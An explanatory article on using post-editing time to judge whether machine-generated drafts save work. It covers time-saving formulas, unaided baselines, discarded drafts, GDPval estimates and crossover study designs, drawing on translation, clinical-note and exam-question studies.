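# Post-editing time as a test of whether generated text is worth using

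## What post-editing time measures

Post-editing time is how long a person takes to make a machine-generated draft fit for its purpose. Comparing it with the time needed to write the same text without the draft shows whether the draft saved any work. Researchers first made this comparison for machine translation in the 1960s, and now also make it for other generated text, such as medical notes.

After a consultation, a doctor has to file a note of the symptoms, the examination and the treatment. If software has transcribed the conversation and generated a note from the transcript, the doctor can either correct that note or write a new one. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) compared how long the two took for three doctors using mock consultations, and correcting was quicker in almost every case. The study had a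 practical motive, since physicians spend up to 44% of their time on clerical tasks, according to a US estimate it cites.

A doctor who corrects a generated note is post-editing. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, traces the word to the early days of machine translation, when people sent a text to the system, waited for the output and then edited it. How much correcting a draft needs depends on what the text is for. Translation agencies distinguish light post-editing, which stops once the text is comprehensible, from full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a human translation. O'Brien doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly, since organisations differ over which fixes are essential. Editing times are therefore hard to interpret unless the editors worked to a stated standard.

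The other half of the comparison is the unaided baseline, which is the time it takes to produce a comparable text without the draft, using whatever other tools the writer normally has. The doctor can still use the templates in the records system, and the translator can still use the dictionary. This baseline is fairly demanding because it represents a competent person doing the job in the usual way. In evaluation generally, "baseline" often means a crude system that any serious one ought to beat, such as word-for-word translation, an example Sparck Jones gave in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*.

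Timing an editor is a form of extrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by its effect on a task outside the text, in this case finishing a document. Intrinsic evaluation judges a text by its own properties, through ratings, error counts or automatic scores. The two can disagree, so a highly rated draft may still be slow to fix. *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) collects examples of such disagreement. In one experiment, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but diagnosed better with the descriptions. In a comparison of 15 text-generation systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but their correlations with how well people performed a task using the texts were either insignificant or negative.

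### Time saving and throughput

Write Tw for the unaided baseline and Te for the time with the draft. The time saving is the share of the writing time that disappears:

s = 1 − Te/Tw

Translation companies more often report throughput, the text completed per unit of time, usually in words per hour. A text of n words gives a throughput of n/Tw without the draft and n/Te with it. The n cancels, and the throughput gain is

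g = Tw/Te − 1

To get from one to the other, note that Tw/Te = 1 + g, so Te/Tw = 1/(1 + g), and therefore

s = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

If a doctor needs four minutes to write a note and three to correct a generated one, the time saving is 25% and the throughput gain is 33%. When editing saves time, the throughput gain is always the larger figure. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) reported an average throughput gain of 74% in a test at the software company Autodesk. That is a time saving of about 43% (1 − 1/1.74), which cuts an hour of translating to roughly 34 minutes. A reader who mistook the 74% for a time saving would expect about 16 minutes.

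The gap between the percentage gain in throughput and the percentage of time saved widens as the effect grows. Doubling throughput, a gain of 100%, saves half the time, and a tenfold increase saves 90%. When a draft slows the writer down, the percentage change in time is the larger of the two. In a 1966 experiment, the fastest translator produced 19.5 words a minute when translating and 9.2 when post-editing, so throughput fell by 53% while the time spent on each word rose by 112%.

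The conversion from throughput gain to time saved is exact for a single pair of times or for two totals, but it fails for an average of several people's gains. Suppose one editor gains nothing and another doubles in speed. Their mean throughput gain is 50%, which the formula converts to a saving of 33%, but their actual savings are zero and 50%, which average 25%.

### Time as a condition of adoption

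Moramarco and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing time: it is simple to measure, and it "provides a gate for adoption".

Post-editing time is relatively simple to measure. An evaluator needs a clock and a rule for starting and stopping it, but no rating scale or guidance on using one. The doctors in the 2021 study found it hard and slow to score the notes, but not to edit them. In *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, however, Koponen (2016) warns that outside the laboratory, editors' own reports of their time are often incomplete and the tools for recording it properly are not always available.

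Another advantage of time is that a buyer can put a price on it and include it in a budget, which isn't possible with a fluency rating of 3.9 out of 5. Autodesk ran its test to forecast how much machine translation would save the company. Without timings, people can misprice the work. *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, an appendix to the report of the US committee known as ALPAC, describes the 1966 experiment, in which eleven translators each named a reduced rate at which they would post-edit. Ten of them offered a larger discount than their gain in speed justified. One would have accepted a third of the normal rate even though post-editing went slightly slower than ordinary translation.

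The most important of these arguments concerns adoption. Suppose correcting a note takes five minutes, writing one takes four, and the finished notes are equally good. The doctor then loses a minute by using the draft, however highly it is rated. Ratings can help a developer pick the best of five systems, but that system's output may still take longer to fix than to replace. For any tool meant to save labour, editing time must therefore be shorter than writing time (Te < Tw). This condition is not sufficient, because the saving must also cover the software and training, and because the comparison assumes finished texts of equal quality.

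A generated draft that slows the writer down might still be worth using if the finished text is better or the writer is less tired at the end of the day. Justifying the tool on those grounds requires measuring text quality or fatigue instead of post-editing time.

### Temporal, technical and cognitive effort

Post-editing time is weakest as a measure of fatigue. The standard explanation comes from Hans-Peter Krings, whose study of post-editing appeared in English in 2001. Krings distinguished three kinds of effort: temporal (the time spent on post-editing), technical (the edits made) and cognitive (the mental work done). Later productivity studies took up these categories, as Lesznyák (2026) notes in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development*.

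A computer can measure technical effort by logging keystrokes or by computing the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text. Changing "drink" to "drunk", for example, takes one replacement. Cognitive effort covers reading the draft, comparing it with the source, noticing errors and deciding what to do about them.

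Post-editing time includes both typing and thinking, while an edit count measures only the changes. A generated note that leaves out a symptom may need only five more words, but the doctor will find the gap only by checking the whole note against what the patient said. Post-editing time includes that checking, but the total doesn't show how the time divides between typing and thinking. In the Autodesk test, machine drafts cut the time translators spent typing by 70% and their pauses, when they were presumably reading and thinking, by only 31%.

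Post-editing time also doesn't measure how hard an editor is thinking. Psychologists define cognitive effort as the amount of a person's limited processing capacity that a task uses (Nunes Vieira, 2017, *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*). Two editors might each spend ten minutes on a note, one concentrating hard and the other fairly relaxed, and their temporal effort would be identical. Researchers can't measure the difference directly, so they infer it from eye movements, pauses or the editors' own ratings.

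The ALPAC data indicate that the speed of post-editing doesn't always match how easy it feels. One translator found post-editing harder than translating, yet sped up from 5.9 words a minute to 9.6. Another found it easier but slowed down from 4.2 to 3.9. These translators timed themselves on two different passages, so the exact figures are only rough. A doctor in the 2021 study had a similar worry about generated notes: correcting one might be quicker than writing one but more demanding, because the doctor has to read someone else's account critically to fix it. O'Brien argues that faster production isn't worthwhile if it leaves translators burned out.

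### What readers get from the text

Post-editing time measures how much work a text makes for its editor, which can differ from how well the text serves someone who reads it uncorrected. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two machine translations as an example. One has lost the word "not" and advises people to buy a product that the original warned them against. The other, about a battery, reads "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last." An editor can fix the first by adding one word, while the second needs at least five edits. The first is therefore better when judged by editing effort, but much worse for a reader who receives it uncorrected, because the battery sentence is ugly but understandable.

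Post-editing time also does not show whether the text achieves its purpose. In *Evaluation in NLG*, a talk on natural language generation (the production of text by computer), Belz and Reiter (2005) describe a trial in which 2,000 smokers received either a letter tailored to them by a program, a standard letter or no letter. The tailored letters were not significantly better than the standard ones at getting people to quit. That result would have been the same even if clinic staff could have corrected each letter in seconds. Moramarco and colleagues likewise list patient satisfaction and the note's usefulness to the next doctor as outcomes they would have to study separately.

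Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that a medical system whose output is harmful in 0.1% of cases is unacceptable, however good the rest is. Post-editing time is a poor measure of such rare, serious errors, because one bad note in a thousand barely changes the average. Worse, when an editor trusts the draft too much and skips the checking, this counts as time saved.

### From translation to other generated text

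The idea of post-editing is about as old as machine translation. Koponen describes a 1958 RAND Corporation plan for translating Russian scientific papers, in which the editors would need good English but no Russian. In ALPAC's 1966 experiment, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they translated or post-edited. The committee concluded that post-editing was not worth the effort, and its verdict helped to end American funding. The European Union and the Pan-American Health Organization nonetheless began using post-editing in the 1970s. As the drafts improved, companies began to run their own timed tests.

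Researchers later studied post-editing of other kinds of generated text, at first without timing it. In the SumTime project of the early 2000s, forecasters corrected computer-written weather forecasts and researchers analysed the edits. Work on document summaries was slower to follow. Moramarco and colleagues suspect that this is partly because an editor has to read the whole document to check its summary, which may cancel most of the benefit. A doctor who has just held the consultation does not need to do that reading, which makes consultation notes an unusually promising case.

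Extrinsic evaluation of any kind remained uncommon. Reiter (2022), in *we need more extrinsic task evaluation*, recalled that a medical colleague was unpleasantly surprised by how little research on generated medical text looked at clinical outcomes, costs or productivity. Four years later, Reiter still found very little work on real-world impact. Meanwhile, scoring a generated text by its similarity to a human-written one, which is one of the easier alternatives, had lost much of its value because the generated text may be the better of the two. Measuring editing time requires no model answer, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

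Recent studies have had to adapt the comparison to their material. In *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), a study of grammar correction, professional editors corrected 5,789 original sentences and also the versions that each of two correction programs had produced, while a survey tool logged the time for every sentence. The unaided baseline here is also editing, since nobody writes anything from scratch. *StepWrite* (2025) evaluates a tool for composing text by speech and reports both the time people spent revising and the total including drafting. Users of such a tool help make the draft, so they have already spent some minutes on it before post-editing starts.

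## Defining the comparison: what counts as unaided writing and which minutes to count

Before measuring whether generated notes save its doctors time, a clinic must decide what the doctors may use when they write without a generated draft, which consultations to include, and when timing starts and stops. Any of these choices can change the measured result from a saving to a loss.

### What the writer would otherwise do

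The unaided baseline should be whatever the writer would do without generated drafts, including using their usual tools. A doctor might dictate to speech-recognition software. A translator would usually have a translation memory, which stores earlier translations and shows them when a similar sentence comes up.

Suppose a hospital letter takes 12 minutes to type, 7 to dictate and 8 to finish from a generated draft. The draft saves 33% of the time compared with typing but adds 14% compared with dictation. In a hospital where doctors dictate, only the comparison with dictation matters, and an evaluator who takes away the dictation software for the test is timing a way of working that nobody there uses. Writers who are given a draft should also keep their usual tools. If a translator gains a machine translation but loses the translation memory, the evaluator can't tell how much each change affected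 the time.

The right baseline can change within a few years. If staff already paste their jottings into a general chatbot, the baseline for a new note-writing product should include a chatbot, because the buyer wants to know what the product adds. A researcher asking whether generated text is worth having at all would exclude every generated draft from the baseline. A study has to state which question it answers, since the same product could pass one test and fail the other.

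### Which texts to time

A timing result applies to a workload only if the texts in the test resemble those in the workload. Testing on a random sample of last month's consultations or documents, rather than a set the developer picked, makes that likely.

The choice of task can matter a great deal. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with business consultants, in an experiment that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-examines. On work that suited the model, consultants who had it took 25% less time and produced better answers. The experimenters also chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. On that task, 84.5% of consultants working without GPT-4 got the right answer. Those with it took 18% less time, but only 71% were right. Those who had also received an overview of prompting took 30% less time, but only 60% were right. A study that used only one of these kinds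 of task would have given a misleading picture of the tool.

Choosing the texts after seeing the results can also make a system look better than it is. Lijo imagines a system that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. An evaluator collects ten drafts for each task and keeps the tasks on which at least nine drafts were good. By luck alone, 38% of the tasks qualify, and the success rate on them appears to be 93%. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of each task's drafts to select tasks and the other half to measure success.

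Including a few human-written drafts, as Moramarco and colleagues did, also helps show roughly how much time an excellent draft would save.

### Minutes that are easy to leave out

The computer's own time is the easiest to measure, and usually the least informative. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, a pilot evaluation, reports that a model wrote feedback on a student's quiz in 34 seconds, about 15 times faster than teaching staff, who took an average of 508 seconds to mark a quiz and write feedback by hand. But staff then spent 56 minutes reviewing and amending the model's feedback on 20 quizzes. The whole job therefore took about 67 minutes, against an estimated 2.8 hours by hand, which is only 2.5 times faster. The staff could not safely have skipped the review. They changed eight of the 20 pieces, four of them in major ways, typically because the model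 had omitted a serious side effect or a reason not to give the drug.

Requesting a draft also takes time. The writer may have to find the source documents, write instructions and revise those instructions after a poor first attempt. Waiting counts only if the writer can't do anything else meanwhile. If the software prepares a note while the doctor is washing their hands, the wait doesn't count, but the time a translator spends watching a progress bar does.

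Reading time is harder to handle, because someone who summarises a report has to read it with or without a draft. Say the reading takes 20 minutes, after which writing a summary takes 10 and editing a draft takes 8. The draft saves 2 minutes out of 30, or 7%. If timing starts after the reading, the saving appears to be 20%. If the unaided writers' reading time is counted and the editors don't read the report at all, the saving appears to be 73%, but the editors haven't checked the summaries against the report.

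An evaluator timing doctors' notes can leave the consultation out of both the writing time and the post-editing time, because it has to take place anyway. The doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues had not held the consultations themselves, so they listened to a recording before the timed writing began. This put them in roughly the position of the treating doctor, though Moramarco and colleagues concede that listening to a consultation isn't quite the same as conducting one.

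How long an editor spends checking facts is partly up to the editor. Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same generated brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 84 minutes rather than 56, but someone will later have to find and correct the two errors. The evaluator therefore needs to tell editors how thoroughly to check, and to count any time a second reviser spends on the finished text.

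The last item is discarded drafts, which are easily left out of the data. In the consultation study, one doctor was so frustrated by a generated note that they pasted in the note they had already written instead of editing it. Moramarco and colleagues left the corresponding timings blank. A full account would have counted the time the doctor spent reading the draft, plus the 3 minutes 53 seconds they had spent writing their own note. Averaging only the remaining times excludes one of the worst drafts in the study.

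### The expected time with a draft

These minutes fit into a short formula. Every draft costs Tg to request, including any unavoidable waiting, and Tr to read and check. The writer then discards a share p of the drafts and writes those texts unaided, which takes Tw each. The remaining share, 1 − p, needs correcting, which takes Te each. Te now stands for the correcting alone, and T for the whole expected time with a draft:

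T = Tg + Tr + (1 − p)Te + pTw

Suppose a draft takes half a minute to request, 2 minutes to read and 4 to correct, while writing the text unaided takes 10 minutes. The writer discards a quarter of the drafts. Then

T = 0.5 + 2 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 8 minutes

and the time saving is 20%. An evaluator who drops the discarded drafts from the data gets 0.5 + 2 + 4 = 6.5 minutes, and reports a saving of 35%.

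To find the discard share at which the drafts stop paying, set T equal to Tw and solve for p:

p = (Tw − Tg − Tr − Te)/(Tw − Te) = 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58

Each draft the writer keeps saves 3.5 minutes, and each draft the writer discards wastes 2.5 minutes. If the writer discards 58% of drafts, the time saved equals the time wasted.

The baseline enters this calculation twice, as the time to beat and as the time needed to replace a discarded draft. If a template cuts unaided writing from 10 minutes to 6, the expected time with a draft also falls, but only from 8 minutes to 7, so using the drafts goes from saving 20% of the time to adding 17%.

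Even if every draft were perfect, the writer would still spend 2.5 minutes requesting and checking it, so the saving could not exceed 75%. Lijo points out more generally that time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the gain, however good the model is.

The formula assumes that texts whose drafts the writer discards take no longer to write than the others. This is often doubtful, because a text the software drafts badly may also be hard for the writer. Suppose the texts with discarded drafts take 14 minutes to write and the rest about 8 minutes 40 seconds, so that the average is still 10 minutes. The expected time with a draft then rises to 9 minutes, and the saving halves to 10%. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by timing how long writers take to rewrite the texts whose drafts they discard. The formula may also understate the saving, because a writer may need only seconds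 to recognise a hopeless draft. If the writer rejects bad drafts after half a minute instead of two minutes, the original saving of 20% becomes 24%.

### OpenAI's calculation in GDPval

OpenAI made a similar calculation for its GDPval benchmark, a collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how long 220 of these tasks would take an expert who first tried an AI model. On average a task took 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to produce its attempt, which expert graders preferred to a human professional's work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's version is not the better one, the expected time is

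4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast, a time saving of 11%. If only the model's running time were counted, GPT-5 would appear 90 times as fast as the expert. By the fuller calculation, the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, slowed the expert down. With GPT-5's running time, the expert would break even on time at a win rate of about 28%.

This calculation sets the discard share p at 0.61 and the correcting time Te at zero, so the expert either accepts the model's work as it is or discards it. These assumptions are unfavorable to the model, because work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that 29% and could use the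 rest unchanged, the expected time would be about 185 minutes, a speedup of 2.2 times. Lijo instead varies the time needed to fix a failed attempt from zero to that of a complete redo, which puts GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56.

The upper figure depends on review time, which better models don't shorten by themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that a later model won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on the benchmark. If a tie counts as usable and the other figures stay the same, the expert would be about 2.3 times as fast and spend 109 of the remaining 175 minutes on review.

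Several of the inputs are rough. The experts reported their own unaided times rather than being timed, though other professionals checked the reports. The review time comes from graders who were new to the task and had to rank at least two pieces of work, so someone who already knew the task might need less. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time an employer would normally spend reviewing a human's work, which also puts the model at a disadvantage.

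Other choices favour the model. GDPval excludes tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, and it supplies complete instructions without counting the time spent writing them. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. The time spent writing a request is therefore linked to the share of drafts discarded, and an employee who saves five minutes by writing a vague request may lose that time if the draft has to be discarded.

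Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who rejects poor attempts and asks for another until one is good enough. At a win rate of 39%, this takes an average of 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 attempts and a total of 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand. But that figure assumes the model is equally likely to succeed on every task. Suppose it wins 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, which still averages 39%. The hard tasks would need an average of ten attempts each, and the average time across all tasks would rise to 651 minutes, far longer than doing the work by hand, although a sensible expert would give up sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their calculation also overstates the time in one respect, because the expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review later attempts faster.

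### Discards in a study of exam questions

Asking for another draft works better when any good draft will do. A teacher who needs 50 exam questions on a textbook can throw away a bad one and take the next. *A computer-aided environment for generating multiple-choice test items* (Mitkov, Ha and Karamanis, 2006) tested a program that wrote multiple-choice questions from sentences in a linguistics textbook. For example, it turned a statement that transitive verbs require objects into "Which kind of verbs require objects?" and offered modal, phrasal and active verbs as wrong answers.

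The program generated 575 questions, which two linguistics students divided between them. They discarded 247 because they missed the important concepts or needed too much revision. Of the 328 they kept, 20 needed no changes and 145 needed major ones. The work took 540 minutes, including time spent on rejects. That is 1 minute 39 seconds for each usable question, although the paper prints 1 minute 36. The same students then wrote 65 questions by hand from another chapter in 450 minutes, or 6 minutes 55 seconds each. The program therefore saved about 76% of their time per usable question.

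Dividing by all 575 questions would have given 56 seconds each and a saving of 86%, but 43% of those questions were useless. The count of usable questions is slightly uncertain. *Computer-Aided Generation of Multiple-Choice Tests*, Mitkov and Ha's earlier account of the same exercise, gives 300 questions for the 540 minutes, or 1 minute 48 seconds each, which lowers the saving only to 74%.

A third student worked with a purpose-built editing screen that listed alternative wrong answers. She kept 90 of 300 questions and took 150 minutes, or 1 minute 40 seconds for each usable one. More than a year later she wrote 40 by hand in 240 minutes, or 6 minutes each. Editing therefore took her 72% less time per usable question, even though she discarded 70% of the drafts, a higher share than the 58% break-even point in the earlier example. She still saved time because she didn't have to write a replacement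 for each discard. She spent an average of 30 seconds on each draft, corrections included, and each one she kept saved her six minutes of writing.

The discard share depends on the editor as well as the program. The first two students judged the same 90 questions and made the same keep-or-discard decision on only 67 of them. An evaluator who takes p from one editor and Te from another may therefore describe a way of working that matches neither editor's.

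Mitkov and colleagues also tested whether saving time lowered the quality of the questions. In the first classroom test, 30 students answered 24 edited questions and 12 handwritten ones. The edited questions were easier, with 75% correct answers against 59%, but they separated strong students from weak ones significantly better. In a second test with 78 students, 18 questions from the third editor were about as difficult as the handwritten ones, and their wrong answers were better at attracting the weaker students. These results are encouraging but apply only to questions that a linguistics lecturer had approved for the tests. The timings don't include the lecturer's work or show how many of the "usable" questions the lecturer would have rejected.

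The stages are easier to see in a study of a medical licensing exam in Hong Kong. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions from ChatGPT-4o with 100 from a panel of 26 specialists, and everyone involved logged their hours.

| Stage | With ChatGPT-4o (person-hours) | By hand (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
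| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

The model cut writing time by 97% but total time by 74%, because review took almost as long as before. Each question took about 15 minutes with the model and 58 by hand. The linguistics students, who weren't professional test writers, had needed only six or seven minutes to write a question unaided. The Hong Kong procedure would look like a waste of time against the students' baseline, even though it saved the specialists time. A licensing exam demands more planning and review than a classroom quiz, so the time taken to write a question is hard to interpret without knowing the standard the question had to meet.

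The finished sets were not quite equal in Hong Kong either. The 24 candidates answered 78% of the generated questions correctly, compared with 69% of the human-written ones. The two sets were similarly good at separating strong candidates from weak ones, but reviewers judged that more of the generated questions tested simple recall. Without editing, the difference can be larger. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, a study of a dentistry exam, found that five of 30 unedited questions from the model Claude had no wrong answer that worked as intended, compared with none of the 30 written by teaching staff.

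## Assigning writers, texts and order

If a doctor writes a note of a consultation and then corrects a generated note of the same consultation, the two times can't be compared fairly, because the doctor starts the second task already knowing what the note should contain. Koehn and Germann (2014) faced the same problem in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, which compared drafts from four translation systems. An editor who had corrected one system's version of a sentence would correct another's faster, having already understood the source and considered the best wording.

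Evaluators avoid this problem by giving each writer different texts to write and to edit, by giving the same texts to different writers, or by leaving a long gap before a writer sees a text again. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Different texts, different writers or a long gap

If the same people write some texts and edit others, their personal speed affects both times and largely cancels out. The comparison still depends on the two sets of texts being equally hard. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) sorted 20 chest scans into two sets of ten, matched on the patients' age and sex, the number of findings and the length of the original conclusions. Each radiologist reported one set from a standard template and the other from a draft, and the set that came with drafts varied between radiologists. Swapping the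 sets should cancel any remaining difference in difficulty, but only if equal numbers of people do each version, which was impossible with three radiologists.

Giving the same texts to different people removes the problem of unequal texts but assumes that the groups are equally fast. Koehn and Germann's four editors averaged 3.0, 4.8, 5.1 and 9.8 seconds a word. Any split of these four into two pairs makes one pair at least 23% faster than the other, even if the drafts are equally good. That is more than the gap between the worst translation system and the other three, which was about 20%.

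Professionals with similar backgrounds probably differ less than these editors, who had never worked as translators, but small groups are still risky. *Computer Assisted Translation with Neural Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing* (2020) randomly split six experienced translators into two groups of three. The group whose drafts a program had already corrected took 26.3% less time, but some of that difference could easily be due to chance in who joined which group. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring speed beforehand. *QE4PE* (2025) used a preliminary editing task to rank translators as faster, average or slower, and *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) balanced its groups on reading speed.

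A long gap between sessions lets the same writer work on the same text twice, on the assumption that the writer forgets it in between. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory of an image could have affected a later reading, and found a median gap of 14 days. Earlier research they cite found that 50 days were enough to remove conscious memory of medical images, while other work found that pictures still remembered after a month might be remembered a year later. These studies tested whether people recognised images, and someone who has spent 20 minutes wording a letter may remember it for longer.

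A gap doesn't remove skill either. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that the idea of a gap comes from drug trials, where researchers wait for a compound to leave the body. People can't unlearn a technique in the same way.

The order of the two sessions still matters after a gap. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays unaided and then, at least four weeks later, report the same X-rays with software that suggested findings and assembled the text. The median time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Any memory of the X-rays or practice from the first session would have shortened the times with the software. Memory probably explains little of such a large drop, since each radiologist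 had reported about 130 X-rays on average. But the first session was live hospital work and the second was a rereading of saved cases, which may have encouraged the radiologists to go faster.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the opposite order in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*. Two neuroradiologists reported 30 brain scans with AI assistance and repeated them unaided three weeks later, so that any remaining familiarity would more likely help the unaided session. One took 28 minutes with assistance and 43 without, and the other took 80 and 101. If familiarity was the only distortion, the true savings were larger. Hong and colleagues don't claim this, because fatigue or changing work habits could have had the opposite effect.

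### A crossover with four groups

A better approach is to vary the order with a crossover design, in which every participant works in both conditions, some starting with one and some with the other. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many participants, and needs fewer still because results usually vary less within one person than between people.

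Here is an invented example with two sets of texts, X and Y. Writing a text from set X takes 20 minutes in the first session. A draft saves 2 minutes, practice saves 4 minutes in the second session, and texts in set Y take 3 minutes longer. Four equal groups cover the possible combinations:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write X: 20 min | Edit Y: 17 min |
| 2 | Write Y: 23 min | Edit X: 14 min |
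| 3 | Edit X: 18 min | Write Y: 19 min |
| 4 | Edit Y: 21 min | Write X: 16 min |

The four writing times average 19.5 minutes and the four editing times 17.5, which recovers the 2 minutes, or 10%, that a draft saves. Averaging the same eight times by session gives 20.5 minutes for the first and 16.5 for the second, a practice effect of 4 minutes. Averaging them by set gives 17 minutes for set X and 20 for set Y, a difference of 3. A group of unusually fast people wouldn't distort these differences, because each group contributes once to each side of every comparison.

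If everyone writes first and edits second, only groups 1 and 2 exist. Writing averages 21.5 minutes and editing 15.5. The drafts appear to save 6 minutes, or 28%, but 4 of those minutes come from practice. Drafts that saved no time would appear to save 19%. If everyone edits first, as in groups 3 and 4, the drafts appear to add 2 minutes. The doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues wrote their own notes before editing the generated ones, so practice could have made the drafts look more useful there too.

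Varying the order isn't enough if each text is always used in the same condition. With only groups 1 and 4, half the people write first and half edit first, but everyone writes X and edits Y. Because Y is harder, the drafts appear to add a minute.

With groups 1 and 3, the comparison of writing with editing is correct, but everyone works on X first. The second session is then only 1 minute faster, because the harder texts offset most of the 4 minutes gained through practice. Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019), in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, used a longer version of this design with four translators at a Swiss bank. All four took the same four texts in the same order, two of them starting with machine translation and two without. After an adjustment for sentences already in the translation memory, every translator was slower on the last text than on the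 one before, by 15% to 39%. The design gives no way to tell whether they were slower because they may have been tired or because the text may have been harder.

Even with four groups, the design assumes that a draft saves as much time in one order as in the other. Suppose people who edit first pick up phrases that they reuse when writing, and so write 2 minutes faster than the table shows. This carryover effect reduces the average saving from 2 minutes to 1. Comparing the groups session by session can suggest carryover, because the editors are 2 minutes faster than the writers in the first session but there is no difference in the second. However, the same pattern would appear if groups 1 and 2 simply contained slower people. The first session is free of carryover, but using only that session means comparing different writers again.

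Many researchers overlook carryover. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments in software engineering, all from papers that cited guidelines on analysing such designs. Only about 3% of the experiments included carryover in the analysis.

Switching between writing and editing within one text makes carryover more likely, because a term chosen while editing one sentence will help with the next. Koehn and Germann also noticed that editors speed up as they move through a news story. It is safer to assign whole texts to one condition. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) did this with short documents and gave each translator a different sequence of writing and editing.

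### Experience and practice

Students are cheaper to recruit than professionals, but they work differently. Moorkens and O'Brien (2015), in *Post-Editing Evaluations*, asked nine professional translators and 35 students to edit machine translations of helpdesk texts. The professionals processed about 1,390 words an hour and the students about 560. The students also made fewer edits and left more errors, including a misspelled German apology that every professional corrected.

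Those speeds don't show who gains more from a draft, because nobody in the study translated without one. Slow writers have more time to save, but they may also struggle to tell whether a draft is right. In Lesznyák's study, translation trainees who post-edited took 41 minutes on average and those who translated from scratch took 46, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lesznyák suggests that trainees waste time checking passages that are already correct, though confirming this would require a record of how they worked.

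*Astra* (2026), a study of a program that drafts reports on CT scans, compared three junior radiologists with three who had held their licences for five to ten years. On chest scans, the program cut drafting time by 28.5% for the juniors and 30.7% for the others. On abdominal scans, the savings were 16.1% and 6.1%. These results are too mixed, and come from too few people, to provide a reliable way to correct for testing the wrong group, so the participants should be the people who will use the drafts.

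Experience can also affect errors. *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-editing* describes an earlier experiment with eight translators. The less experienced translators made more errors when translating from scratch than when editing machine output. The more experienced ones made slightly more errors overall, possibly because they had grown used to the machine's mistakes. A study that uses only beginners may therefore overstate how much drafts would improve the quality of an experienced team's work.

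Unfamiliar software usually makes the saving look too small. If only the editors have to learn a new tool, their editing time includes the time they spend learning it. Even if the tool slows writers and editors equally, the percentage saving shrinks. For example, adding 2 minutes to both a 10-minute writing task and an 8-minute editing task reduces the saving from 20% to 17%. Sarti and colleagues nevertheless chose a tool that most translators wouldn't know, so that nobody would have an advantage. Läubli and colleagues kept the bank's usual software, which makes their times a better guide to that office but harder to compare with times from elsewhere.

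Practice rounds reduce the time people spend learning during the timed work. Translators in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) did a warm-up exercise a week before the timed work, and the translators at the Swiss bank had been post-editing for three months and had received four hours of training. People usually have years of practice at writing and little at editing drafts, so skipping the practice rounds tends to understate how much time editing would eventually save them. Practising on texts that resemble the timed ones, but only in the editing condition, would tend to overstate the saving.

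### Instructions, pay and the source of the draft

Instructions can alter the result by changing how much editors do. An evaluator who asks editors for an understandable text but writers for a polished one will overstate the time that editing saves. Translators in the *DivEMT* experiment had to reach publishable quality whether they edited a draft or translated from scratch, and editors could delete a draft that would take too long to fix.

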